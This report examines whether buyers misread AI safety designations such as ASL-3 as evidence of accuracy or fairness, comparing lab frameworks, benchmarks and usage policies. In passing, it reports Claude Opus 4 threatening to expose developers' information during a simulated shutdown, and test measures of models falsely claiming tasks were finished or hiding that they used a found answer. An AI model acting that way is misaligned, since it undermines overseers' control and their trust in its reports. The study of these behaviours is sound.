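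A month after the release of Opus 4, Martin (2025), who teaches at Suffolk Law School, explained Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to lawyers in *The AI Law Professor*, a column written with the Thomson Reuters Institute. The column places most legal AI tools at ASL-2 and describes them as helpful, occasionally prone to hallucination, but "ultimately harmless". However, Anthropic doesn't base its levels on hallucination. Hallucinations also may not be harmless to a lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case.

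Martin also misstated why Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic did so because of the weapons-related test results, but Martin presented the protections as a way to stop Opus 4 from acting on its threats. The model had reportedly threatened to expose developers' personal information when researchers simulated a shutdown before the release.

The error that matters most to a law firm concerns confidentiality. Martin cited 95% effectiveness against jailbreaks and took it to mean that clever prompting was much less likely to extract sensitive client information. But classifiers that detect weapons-related content are not designed to stop a prompt that extracts the terms of a client's merger, and securing the model's weights does not protect the firm's files.

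Martin's column includes Anthropic's own account of the classifiers, with its phrase about a narrow range of harmful information, and notes that ASL-3 doesn't target legal work. So ignorance of the safeguards' scope can't fully explain the mistake.

Martin did not take the label to cover accuracy. In the column, Martin calls for human verification of all AI output, especially citations and factual claims, and likens the oversight a model needs to what a firm would give a summer associate. Even on confidentiality, Martin gives a "red light" for privileged client data unless the client has explicitly consented. A firm could accept Martin's misreading and still act sensibly if it followed the rest of the column.

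### OpenAI's "High"

Two accounts of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, treat the label "High capability" as a warning, though buyers could take it as praise. Fortune (2026) explained that OpenAI thought the model good enough at coding and reasoning to enable real cyber harm, so it also treated the label, reasonably, as a sign of coding ability. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary for business readers, correctly gave the cybersecurity designation as "High capability" but changed the one for biology and chemistry to "High risk". If anything, that error would make a buyer warier.

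A more clerical error appears in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks AI companies' policies for compliance teams. Its entry *Preparedness Framework Risk Rating* records a "medium" rating for GPT-5 in four categories: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. It called the decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had also already removed persuasion from the framework.

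ConductAtlas marked its confidence as medium and noted that the page it had captured was incomplete and that it couldn't extract the exact wording of the rating. Yet the entry displays a passage in quotation marks as an excerpt from OpenAI's system card. The entry also includes a verified cryptographic hash and a permanent identifier that ConductAtlas describes as suitable for legal filings and compliance documentation. A hash can show that a stored copy hasn't changed, but not that the summary is right.

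ConductAtlas advises compliance teams to document the rating in their AI risk inventory. A team that did so would have an entry that is falsely reassuring about weapons and other catastrophic risks. ConductAtlas doesn't suggest that the rating covers accuracy or fairness, so this is a case of a label being misreported to a buyer, not of credential drift.

### What buyers have said about choosing a lab

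The closest case to a purchase based on a designation comes from Anthropic's marketing. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is based on an interview with Joel Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools such as Westlaw and CoCounsel Legal. Hron said Anthropic's approach to building AI for businesses had appealed most to the company, and he cited transparency, safety and responsible development. Anthropic adds in the write-up that the deciding factor wasn't a benchmark.

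So a lab's reputation for safety did help to sell a model to Thomson Reuters, whose customers are lawyers and accountants, and may have decided which lab the company worked with. But Hron didn't mention ASL or any other designation, and Thomson Reuters still tests models. His team asks whether a new model's work would pass the review that lawyers carry out before relying on it. They want a system that validates its own citations, stays dependable over long chains of tool use, and brings in a person for the hardest jobs.

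Other customers have given similar accounts. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Dan Galperin, who runs the health-technology company League, says that security is League's first question about everything and that Anthropic clearly treats it the same way. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales sheet from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quotes Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks. He said that one of nCino's first questions about each provider concerned its trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. He then praised the model's performance. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, liked Claude's ability to limit unsafe or deceptive behaviour and reported that Claude's code was accurate throughout GitLab's own testing.

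The sales sheet shows more about Anthropic than about its customers. Anthropic correctly explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained at AI Safety Level 2 because it didn't need stricter protections than those already in place. Under a heading about what this means for the customer's business, Anthropic then promises that its safety measures will bring fewer PR crises, less downtime and a lower chance of regulatory fines. It adds that its scaling policy can help drive the customer's own strategy for responsible AI. In an example about DoorDash, it credits Claude with the ability to mitigate hallucinations.

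Anthropic never claims in the sheet that ASL-2 makes a model accurate. But the sheet is short and covers the weapons policy, the hallucinations and the fines all under the heading of safety, so a busy reader may well not separate them. If buyers do read too much into designations, some may have learned to do so from the labs.

All of these customers appear in material Anthropic chose to publish, so they are probably more impressed by its safety work than the average buyer. None of them distinguishes the designation from other things a buyer might mean by "safety", such as data protection.

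### Writers and buyers who get it right

Tech Jacks Solutions wrote *AI Safety Levels (ASL) Explained* in June 2026 for readers including people who evaluate models for procurement. It explains that Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, not everyday content moderation or bias. It advises buyers to enter the label in their own risk register "rather than treating it as a substitute for your own controls". It also warns that a safety level doesn't describe how a vendor handles customers' data, a warning that would have helped Martin's readers.

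Other advisers to buyers don't use the label. Clio's *How to Use AI Safely in Your Law Firm* defines safe use by client confidentiality, outputs that a lawyer can verify, the profession's ethics rules, and the lawyer's accountability for the final product. EFROS, a small consultancy, scores AI vendors on their contracts, audits and published documents. It acknowledges Anthropic's focus on safety research but gives Claude a C and asks for extra controls in regulated work. It doesn't score general-purpose models on Section 1557, the American rule against discrimination in healthcare, because it considers compliance the deployer's responsibility.

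Some buyers have their own tests. Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, built BigLaw Bench to measure how well models do legal work. Fortune (2026) called it the legal industry's most closely watched AI benchmark and reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 90.9%. A law firm can learn something about a model's legal work from that score, which it can't from "ASL-3". BigLaw Bench is still a vendor's test, and a firm with an unusual practice would be overgeneralizing if it assumed the same score for its own cases, but much less than if it inferred accuracy from ASL-3.

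The largest American banks also test for themselves. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *White House Tells Banks to Use Anthropic to Spot Vulnerabilities* relayed a Bloomberg report that these banks were beginning in-house tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the White House was encouraging its use.

These examples don't show how common the mistake is, because they aren't a representative sample. They also over-represent organisations with money and technical staff. A large bank can run its own tests instead of relying on a label. A small clinic with no one to run a test is more of a concern, but small clinics rarely publish accounts of how they choose software.

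### A possible new label from the US government

The designations so far have all come from labs, but banks may soon have a government test to interpret as well. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a licensing scheme.

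An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days of access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm warned that classified thresholds may limit transparency, and wondered whether the government would use the reviews to impose "soft mandates" on developers. In early August the administration announced it had finalised its plans. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three sources, that the White House didn't intend to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies.

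PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* predicted in the same week that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat the test as "something closer to a seal of inspection". Banks, insurers and government contractors already ask technology suppliers for security reviews, penetration tests and compliance certificates, so they could easily ask for a federal assessment too.

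This is only a forecast. PYMNTS gives no example of a bank that has asked for the assessment or dropped a check because of it. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that when the order came out, community bankers welcomed a different part of it, under which the government would help them get cybersecurity tools and frontier models, because large banks had already had an early look at Mythos.

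If the forecast comes true, a misreading of the federal test would be harder to correct than a misreading of ASL-3. Anyone unsure what ASL-3 covers can read Anthropic's report, but a bank couldn't read the federal benchmark or framework, and in August the administration hadn't said which results it would disclose. The term "covered frontier model" is also easy to misunderstand. It means a model whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold, so it marks a potential danger, and the order provides for no pass mark or approval. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model, and a buyer might assume that the model had passed.

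PYMNTS acknowledges that a federal assessment can't determine what happens when a bank connects a model to its own credentials, payment systems, customer data and approval rules. Reports emerged later in August that the White House would extend the scheme to open-weight models, which anyone can download. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* then predicted that banks would ask whether a model was eligible for review, whether the developer submitted it, what findings they could see and what changed afterwards. A bank that asked all this and then did its own validation would be using the assessment properly. So even routine use of the tests in bank purchasing wouldn't by itself show that banks are reading too much into them.

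### How researchers could find out

A survey that asked buyers whether "safety" influenced their choice would provide little evidence, because Hron and Permezel could both truthfully answer yes. It is hard to separate the designation's influence from that of the lab's reputation, the model's general ability and ordinary data security, but an experiment could do it.

Researchers could test this by giving people who approve hospital software a supplier's file on a model that drafts discharge letters. The model, lab, price and results from a small pilot would be the same in every file. One group would get only this information, a second would also read that the model has ASL-3 protections, and a third would instead read about something equally impressive but plainly irrelevant, such as an award for the lab's energy-efficient data centres. If the award raised people's estimates of accuracy as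 much as ASL-3 did, the likely cause would be a favourable impression of the lab in general. If ASL-3 raised them more, people would probably be inferring accuracy from the label itself. Versions for banks and law firms would need only a different task.

Each participant would estimate how many letters in 1,000 would leave out a medicine, and how much that rate would differ between patients who need an interpreter and those who don't. They would also decide whether to spend part of a fixed budget on testing the model on the hospital's own records. This decision matters most, because people can be impressed by a label and still test the model.

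The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 80% of people who see no label would order the test, and that the label cuts this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

With three groups, that makes about 870 people who approve software for a living, which is a lot to recruit.

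Their purchases would also be imaginary. To study real ones, researchers could use freedom-of-information laws to request public hospitals' approval files for AI tools. For each file, they would note whether it mentions a designation such as ASL-3, what the hospital took the designation to show, and whether anyone then tested the model on local records. Files that cite the designation as evidence of accuracy or fairness and contain no local test would suggest that the hospital made this mistake. Researchers would then have to compare them with the same hospitals' approvals of tools without a designation, because a hospital that never tests its software would have skipped the test anyway.

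## Do models with stronger misuse safeguards make fewer errors or treat people more fairly?

A hospital that treated "ASL-3" as a guarantee of accuracy would be reasoning badly, but its conclusion could still be right by luck. If the models with the strongest safeguards also made the fewest mistakes, the label would be a usable guide to accuracy, even if Anthropic didn't design it to measure that.

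Published test results answer part of this question. Models with stronger safeguards tend to get more questions right, mostly because labs add these safeguards to more capable models, which also do better on ordinary questions. They aren't consistently better at indicating uncertainty, and there is little evidence that they treat people more fairly. When a safeguard changes the output of lawful work, it tends to make that output worse.

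### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Both models are old now, but they are unusually easy to compare because Anthropic ran the same tests on both and published the results in one system card.

One of the tests was BBQ, the bias test about Maria and John at the gym. Some of its questions are ambiguous: the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. The other questions include extra context that supplies the answer. The bias score measures how far a model's answers lean towards a stereotype (above zero) or away from it (below zero), so the best score is zero.

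| | Claude Opus 3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
| Accuracy, answer in the text | 79.0% | 84.0% | 86.3% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, ambiguous | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Bias, answer in the text | 0.77% | −0.98% | −1.16% | −0.60% |
| Bias, ambiguous | 1.21% | 0.89% | 0.61% | 0.21% |

Opus 4 did best on every row. When the answer was in the text, it got 8.9% of the questions wrong, about a third fewer than Sonnet 4, which got 13.7% wrong. A deployer who chose Opus 4 for its ASL-3 label would have ended up with the better model on this test.

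The label looks less useful when the three ASL-2 models are compared with each other. Their accuracy on the same questions ranges from 79.0% to 86.3%, a spread of 7.3 points, while the gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is only 4.8 points. Sonnet 4 was more accurate than both older models, but its bias score on these questions was further from zero. All of these bias scores are small, and a difference of half a percentage point is unlikely to matter much to a hospital.

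Anthropic also asked the models open-ended questions about jobs, healthcare, financial advice and politics, varying the gender, race, religion, sexual orientation or region of the person involved. It found no real difference between Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 on these questions. All three sometimes treated groups differently. For example, they more often put cancer screening first for women and heart screening first for men, which Anthropic considered broadly in line with public health advice. It found no pattern of negative discrimination in any of them.

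Opus 4 wasn't clearly better than Sonnet 4 at turning down harmful requests in general. On a large set of requests covering ransomware, hate speech, self-harm and other topics, Sonnet 4 gave a harmless response 98.99% of the time. Opus 4 did so 98.43% of the time on its own and 98.76% with the ASL-3 safeguards on, and the margins of error for Sonnet 4 and the safeguarded Opus 4 overlap. The safeguards did serve their intended purpose, blocking every harmful answer when Anthropic re-ran the biology requests with them in place.

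### Capability as the common cause

Opus 4 was the more capable model overall, which is enough to explain both its label and its better BBQ accuracy:

- greater capability → stronger results on weapons-related tests → higher designation and more safeguards
- greater capability → more correct answers on ordinary tasks

Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder. It makes safeguards and correct answers occur together even though neither causes the other. The classifiers on Opus 4 screened for biological weapons, so they could not have improved its answers about whether Maria or John was the strong one.

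If Anthropic had moved Opus 4 down to ASL-2, as it said it might, the model and its BBQ score would have stayed the same. Before the launch, Anthropic also ran its ASL-3 classifiers on the weaker Sonnet 3.7 and offered outsiders a reward for breaking them. Nobody would expect those classifiers to make Sonnet 3.7 better at reading medical records.

The ideal way to separate the effect of safeguards from that of capability is to change only the safeguards on a single model. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but differ in that Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic reported that Fable's scores were broadly comparable to Mythos's where the extra classifiers did not trigger. Where they did, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Fable scored about as well as Opus 4.8. This made Fable much weaker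 than Mythos in cybersecurity, because Mythos was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits.

So adding safeguards to a fixed model left most scores about the same and lowered some. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wasn't trying to answer this question, but the comparison is still better evidence than the one between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, because those models differ in both capability and safeguards.

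Opus 4.8 had shown a milder version of the pattern. According to Anthropic, it was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests when run without safeguards, but only comparable when run with them.

Fairness can also change while safeguards stay roughly the same. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same chemical and biological protections, but on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, the score for developers' direct access rose from 86.2% to 97.9%. A deployer who compared only those protections would not have seen this improvement.

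Claude Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards than Sonnet 5.5 and is more capable on most tests, but its honesty results are mixed. In simulated sessions, Opus 5.5 did better on most of eight measures of misleading behaviour, such as flattery and false claims to have finished a task. But Sonnet 5.5 more often resisted pressure to assert something it believed to be false, and was slightly less likely to come across the answer to a programming task and use it without telling the user.

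A buyer who knows nothing else about two models can still use the correlation as a rough hint about accuracy. But general benchmark scores are public and measure capability more directly, so a buyer who has looked at them learns little more about accuracy from the label.

### Wrong answers and blank ones

Reliability depends on both how many questions a model gets right and what it does when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark designed to measure both. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields including health, law and business. The models can't look anything up and are told that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly.

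The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because the formula excludes correct answers, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

In November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing firm that runs the benchmark, put the rate at 28% in its launch announcement, but the rate in the paper is 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both had ASL-3 protections, had the next lowest rates, though Opus 4.1's was nearly twice Haiku 4.5's.

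Whether Haiku 4.5 was also more reliable depends on the cost of a mistake. The published scores allow a rough count for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | about 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |

Compared with Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.1 gave 20 more right answers and about 9 more wrong ones. Opus 4.1 is clearly better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Haiku 4.5 is better if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm. When wrong answers are that harmful, though, both models do more harm than good on these questions, so a hospital shouldn't use either for work that depends on the model's memory alone.

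GPT-5, a model from a different lab, has the same problem. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. (The "high" in the table refers only to the amount of reasoning.) GPT-5 tied for the most right answers in the test, but it gave wrong answers to about four in five of the questions it didn't get right.

The models have improved a great deal since then, but the one that gets the most questions right still doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of questions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It therefore gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong, which is more than half of the 21 it fails to get right. That share is its hallucination rate. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current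 standards, at 8%.

A tiny model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly everything, so a low rate alone is not a good reason to choose one for answering doctors' questions. But the ranking does show that how much a model gets right is separate from how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. Jackson and colleagues found that overall intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate, and that models from three different labs led in the six fields they tested. They advise choosing a model according to the field it will be used in.

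The benchmark has a limit for the hospital with the discharge letters, because its questions test recall, while writing a letter means summarising a record the model is given. A model that makes up answers to these questions may or may not also invent a prescription when summarising a patient's record.

### Do different kinds of safety move together?

Some models might be safer all round, even if a weapons filter has no effect on accuracy. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) offers some evidence on this. Contreras tested 20 commercial models on ten safety policies, with about 25 prompts for each policy, and an AI judge marked the responses as safe or unsafe. A human rater checked 226 of the responses and agreed with the judge on 93% of them. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the testing tool.

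Average scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R, but scores also varied widely by category. Haiku 3.5 scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, while Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation. The mean across all the models was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

Based on Contreras's statistics, the kind of safety accounts for about 64% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for about 15%. After adjustment for differences in difficulty between the ten policies, the average correlation between one kind of safety and another is roughly 0.35. A model that does well on one policy will therefore probably do somewhat better than average on another, but with many exceptions.

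Contreras found no significant difference in average score between any two models. The test was weak because it treated the very large differences between policies as noise.

Model size doesn't explain the ranking very well either. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 85.3%, almost the same as the full GPT-4.1 and well above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.5%. Capability alone can hardly explain these scores, and how each company does its safety training probably matters too.

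The more serious problem for a deployer is what the ten policies leave out. The hate speech and bias policy tests whether a model will produce offensive material, such as a list of national stereotypes. A model could refuse every such request and still make more mistakes in letters about patients who needed an interpreter than in letters about other patients. The misinformation policy is the closest to accuracy, but 12 of the 20 models scored 100% on it, so it can't distinguish among those 12. The tests included Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, so they can't provide another comparison between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

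### Unsafe orders in a clinic

Models differ widely in how often they make severe medical errors. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real primary-care consultations, PPC Land reported in January 2026. The best made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40.

A team led by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, studied a narrower failure, in which a model that can identify the right treatment still follows a harmful instruction from someone in authority. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which appears to be an early version of the team's paper, treats this as a separate problem from hallucination and bias.

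The final paper came out in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 20 models 601 cases, most of them synthetic and 100 from a database of real hospital records. Each model had to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions under differently worded instructions. The researchers repeated the runs until they had more than 10 million outputs.

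The models made a potentially harmful choice 16.6% of the time. Adding a brief reminder to verify the order, or escalate it if it conflicted with safety, reduced this to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models.

That is a sizeable gain from a few sentences that any deployer could write. The reminder didn't change the models' weights or their ability to help with a weapon, so no lab would have had a reason to change a designation. A weapons classifier wouldn't have caught these errors either, because an order for the wrong dose looks like ordinary medicine.

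The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that it doesn't estimate the risk in a working hospital, where nobody presents the options as a multiple-choice question. When they repeated the same case ten times, about a fifth of the sets contained more than one kind of response, and some of these included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tried each case only once could therefore misjudge a model.

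### False alarms and weaker substitutes

Most deployers will never notice a misuse safeguard, but it can lower the quality of the output for those whose lawful work resembles what the filters are designed to detect.

Models themselves now rarely refuse harmless requests. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 0.23%. In 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of a set of sensitive but permitted security tasks, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 also has stronger weapons-related protections than Haiku 4.5, so stronger protections don't necessarily make a model refuse more permitted requests.

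The other possibility is that a separate filter intercepts the request. Fable 5's filters respond to topics in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and send the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this would happen in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests would be harmless. The 5% figure covers all interventions, so the rate of false alarms must be lower. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, nevertheless thought the range of biology questions that triggered the switch was sometimes comically broad.

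An average over all sessions is a poor guide to the experience of a user who works only in medicine. *Anthropic Was Right About One Thing*, by Sakai, describes a case at a company that develops medical records software and a diagnostic assistant. To test how the assistant reasoned, Sakai gave Fable 5 a question from Japan's medical licensing exam about a kidney infection, and the session switched to Opus 4.8. Sakai selected Fable again, but the session switched back to Opus on the next turn. At one point, the system discarded an answer Fable had already begun and started again with the weaker model.

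This is one user's account, and Sakai concedes that the interface doesn't show which component made the decision. But the account fits the behaviour Anthropic announced.

An invented example shows how a hospital's average error rate can mislead it. Suppose Fable leaves a medicine out of 2% of discharge letters and Opus 4.8 leaves one out of 4%. If the filter switches a random 5% of letters from Fable to Opus 4.8, the hospital's overall rate is 2.1%, and nobody would notice the difference. But the filter responds to topics. If it switches 60% of the letters from the infectious diseases ward, that ward's rate is 3.2%, more than 50% higher than elsewhere. Patients with infections would get worse letters because their illnesses resemble topics the filter is meant to block. There is no published evidence that this happens, and a hospital that tested the model only on letters from other wards wouldn't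 find out.

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic still expected its filters to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Organisations in the life sciences can also apply to use Mythos 5.1. A research institute may find the application worthwhile, but a small clinic that gets its model through a software vendor might not know that a switch had taken place.

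## What do labs, government testers and the law already say about the limits of a designation?

A hospital that wanted to know what ASL-3 doesn't cover could piece the answer together from Anthropic's publications. Anthropic has explained which weapons the safeguards target, it requires a qualified person to review medical advice, and its contracts disclaim the accuracy of its models. But this information is scattered, as it is at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No lab tells buyers, in any of the twelve documents and web pages compared below, that a designation is not evidence of accuracy or fairness. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier models requires labs to say so.

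A lab can describe the limits of a label in two ways. It can say only what the label covers, such as "these filters target requests about biological weapons", and leave readers to infer what it doesn't cover. Or it can also state an exclusion, such as "we did not test accuracy in medicine". The difference matters to a buyer who already thinks that "safety" includes accuracy, because a statement of what the label covers does not contradict that belief.

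### The safety frameworks

Anthropic came closest to an explicit exclusion when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and wrote that the new measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". Read literally, this excludes accuracy errors such as a missing blood thinner, which have nothing to do with weapons. But the same sentence also mentions isolated jailbreaks and commonly available facts, so Anthropic probably wrote it for readers worried about misuse. A hospital manager would have to infer that accuracy is one of the "issues".

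The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is vaguer. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic adds that these "are not the only risks we consider important" and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for the others. It doesn't name unequal error rates in loan decisions, though they are clearly one of those other risks.

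Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) similarly covers severe risks and leaves other risks to Google's other practices. It adds Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical Capability Levels and are meant to catch significant risks earlier. Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches neither kind of level to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment" because such a model shouldn't be able to contribute much to a severe-risk scenario. Without that reason, the quotation could be mistaken for clearance to use the model in a clinic.

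For models that do reach a level for misuse, whether the risk counts as "acceptable" depends partly on what other models are available. If other public models are about as capable and have few protections, Google DeepMind may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for weapons, since an attacker could use another model instead, but not for discharge letters, because a wrong dose harms the patient just as much when every other model would have made the same mistake.

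When OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said so and listed the policies that would cover them instead. It also put nuclear and radiological risks into a research category for dangers that don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking. It could have said just as plainly that the framework doesn't cover accuracy or bias.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. Unlike the first, it covers harmful manipulation, so a buyer checking whether OpenAI's safety work extends to manipulative models could get a different answer from each document.

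Some of OpenAI's labels have an advantage over Anthropic's numbers because they name the field as well as the level. Anyone who repeats "critical cyber capabilities", the phrase OpenAI used about Astra, also repeats its scope. "ASL-3" doesn't name a field, though Anthropic's newer "CB-1" does for readers who know that the letters stand for chemical and biological.

### Model cards and summaries

Buyers are more likely to see a designation in a model card or system card than in a framework. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could trace the steps from a test result to a safety claim. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, "medium" risk overall because persuasion scored medium and the other categories scored lower. Samadi warns that readers may remember such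 a label but forget the threshold and tests behind it. With GPT-4o, they could easily forget that the "medium" rating came from the persuasion score.

Google's short card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached no Critical Capability Level, but a separate report defines those levels. The card also lists the model's limitations, so a buyer would at least see some limits near the designation. But a list of limitations can't show which of them the designation took into account.

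Samadi proposes a clearer public chain from evidence to claim, rather than longer documents. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 124 pages, and a long report can make readers confident before they have understood it. Such a chain would help someone check whether ASL-3 was justified, but it could be clear about weapons without covering discharge letters.

Anthropic publishes shorter summaries on its Transparency Hub. The October 2026 entry for Sonnet 5.5 begins its test results with the model's chemical and biological protections and its treatment as CB-1. It then gives results for political even-handedness, made-up facts and catastrophic risks under separate headings, which help a buyer see that Anthropic ran different tests for different things. But the introduction calls all of them "key safety evaluations", and a hurried reader could take CB-1 as the overall result.

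The choice of tests also varies from model to model. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as summarisation, so it is an obvious candidate for discharge letters. The model's summary covers elections, harmful requests to AI agents, attacks through hidden instructions, and catastrophic risks. It includes no result for made-up facts, and Anthropic refers readers to the full system card for anything further. The hospital would therefore learn from the summary that Haiku 5.5 counts as CB-1, but not how often it makes up facts.

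### Sales pages

Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, a sales page for hospitals, insurers and health startups, does not mention designations. Anthropic promises that Claude helps these organizations move faster "without sacrificing accuracy, safety, or compliance". It quotes one customer as saying that "safety is non-negotiable in healthcare" and that Anthropic leads in building models with strong safety foundations. Another customer chose Claude for its performance and Anthropic's reputation for responsible AI.

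Under the heading "AI you can trust", Anthropic mentions "safety guardrails designed for healthcare" but doesn't describe them. It almost certainly doesn't mean the ASL-3 classifiers, which it designed to block weapons-related misuse. A buyer who has read about Anthropic's guardrails in the news might well assume they are the same. In the next sentence, the best on the page, Anthropic says answers can be traced to their source, so customers can "verify before you act".

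The testimonials deserve some skepticism. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers agree to consider in good faith any request for a quotation about why they use the product. They can decline or give an unflattering answer, but Anthropic chooses which quotations to publish.

Google DeepMind goes further than Anthropic. Its public page *Frontier safety* describes its framework as a set of protocols that ensure its most advanced models "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values". None of the framework's capability levels concerns reliability. "Reliable" may mean here that the models stay under control, but a hospital would read it in the ordinary sense. It could then cite the lab itself in support of the mistaken belief that severe-risk safeguards make a model dependable. Further down, the page adds that other Google practices address other risks, which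 partly corrects that reading for anyone who gets that far and sees that it applies to reliability.

### Usage policies and contracts

The labs are much more careful in the documents that bind their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has special requirements for what it calls high-risk recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, insurance and hiring. Before such a recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, or is used to decide anything about them, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. That reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

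These requirements are the same for every Claude model. A doctor has to review a treatment recommendation from a model with ASL-3 protections just as carefully as one from an ASL-2 model. If Anthropic thought its designations indicated clinical reliability, one would expect the requirements to vary with them.

Discharge letters are hard to classify under the policy. Recommending, stopping or adjusting a medicine is high-risk, but internal drafting and summarisation are exempt if they aren't the final recommendation. A letter that tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner would need review, but an internal summary of the patient's stay might not, even if it left out the blood thinner.

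Another exemption lets a customer act without human review, where the law allows, on some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. This is sensible because such decisions rarely harm the individual. But if fairness means equal approval rates for equally valid claims, reviewers who see only the refusals can't check it, because they also need to know how many claims from each group the model approved.

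The other two labs have similar rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI requires human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and employment.

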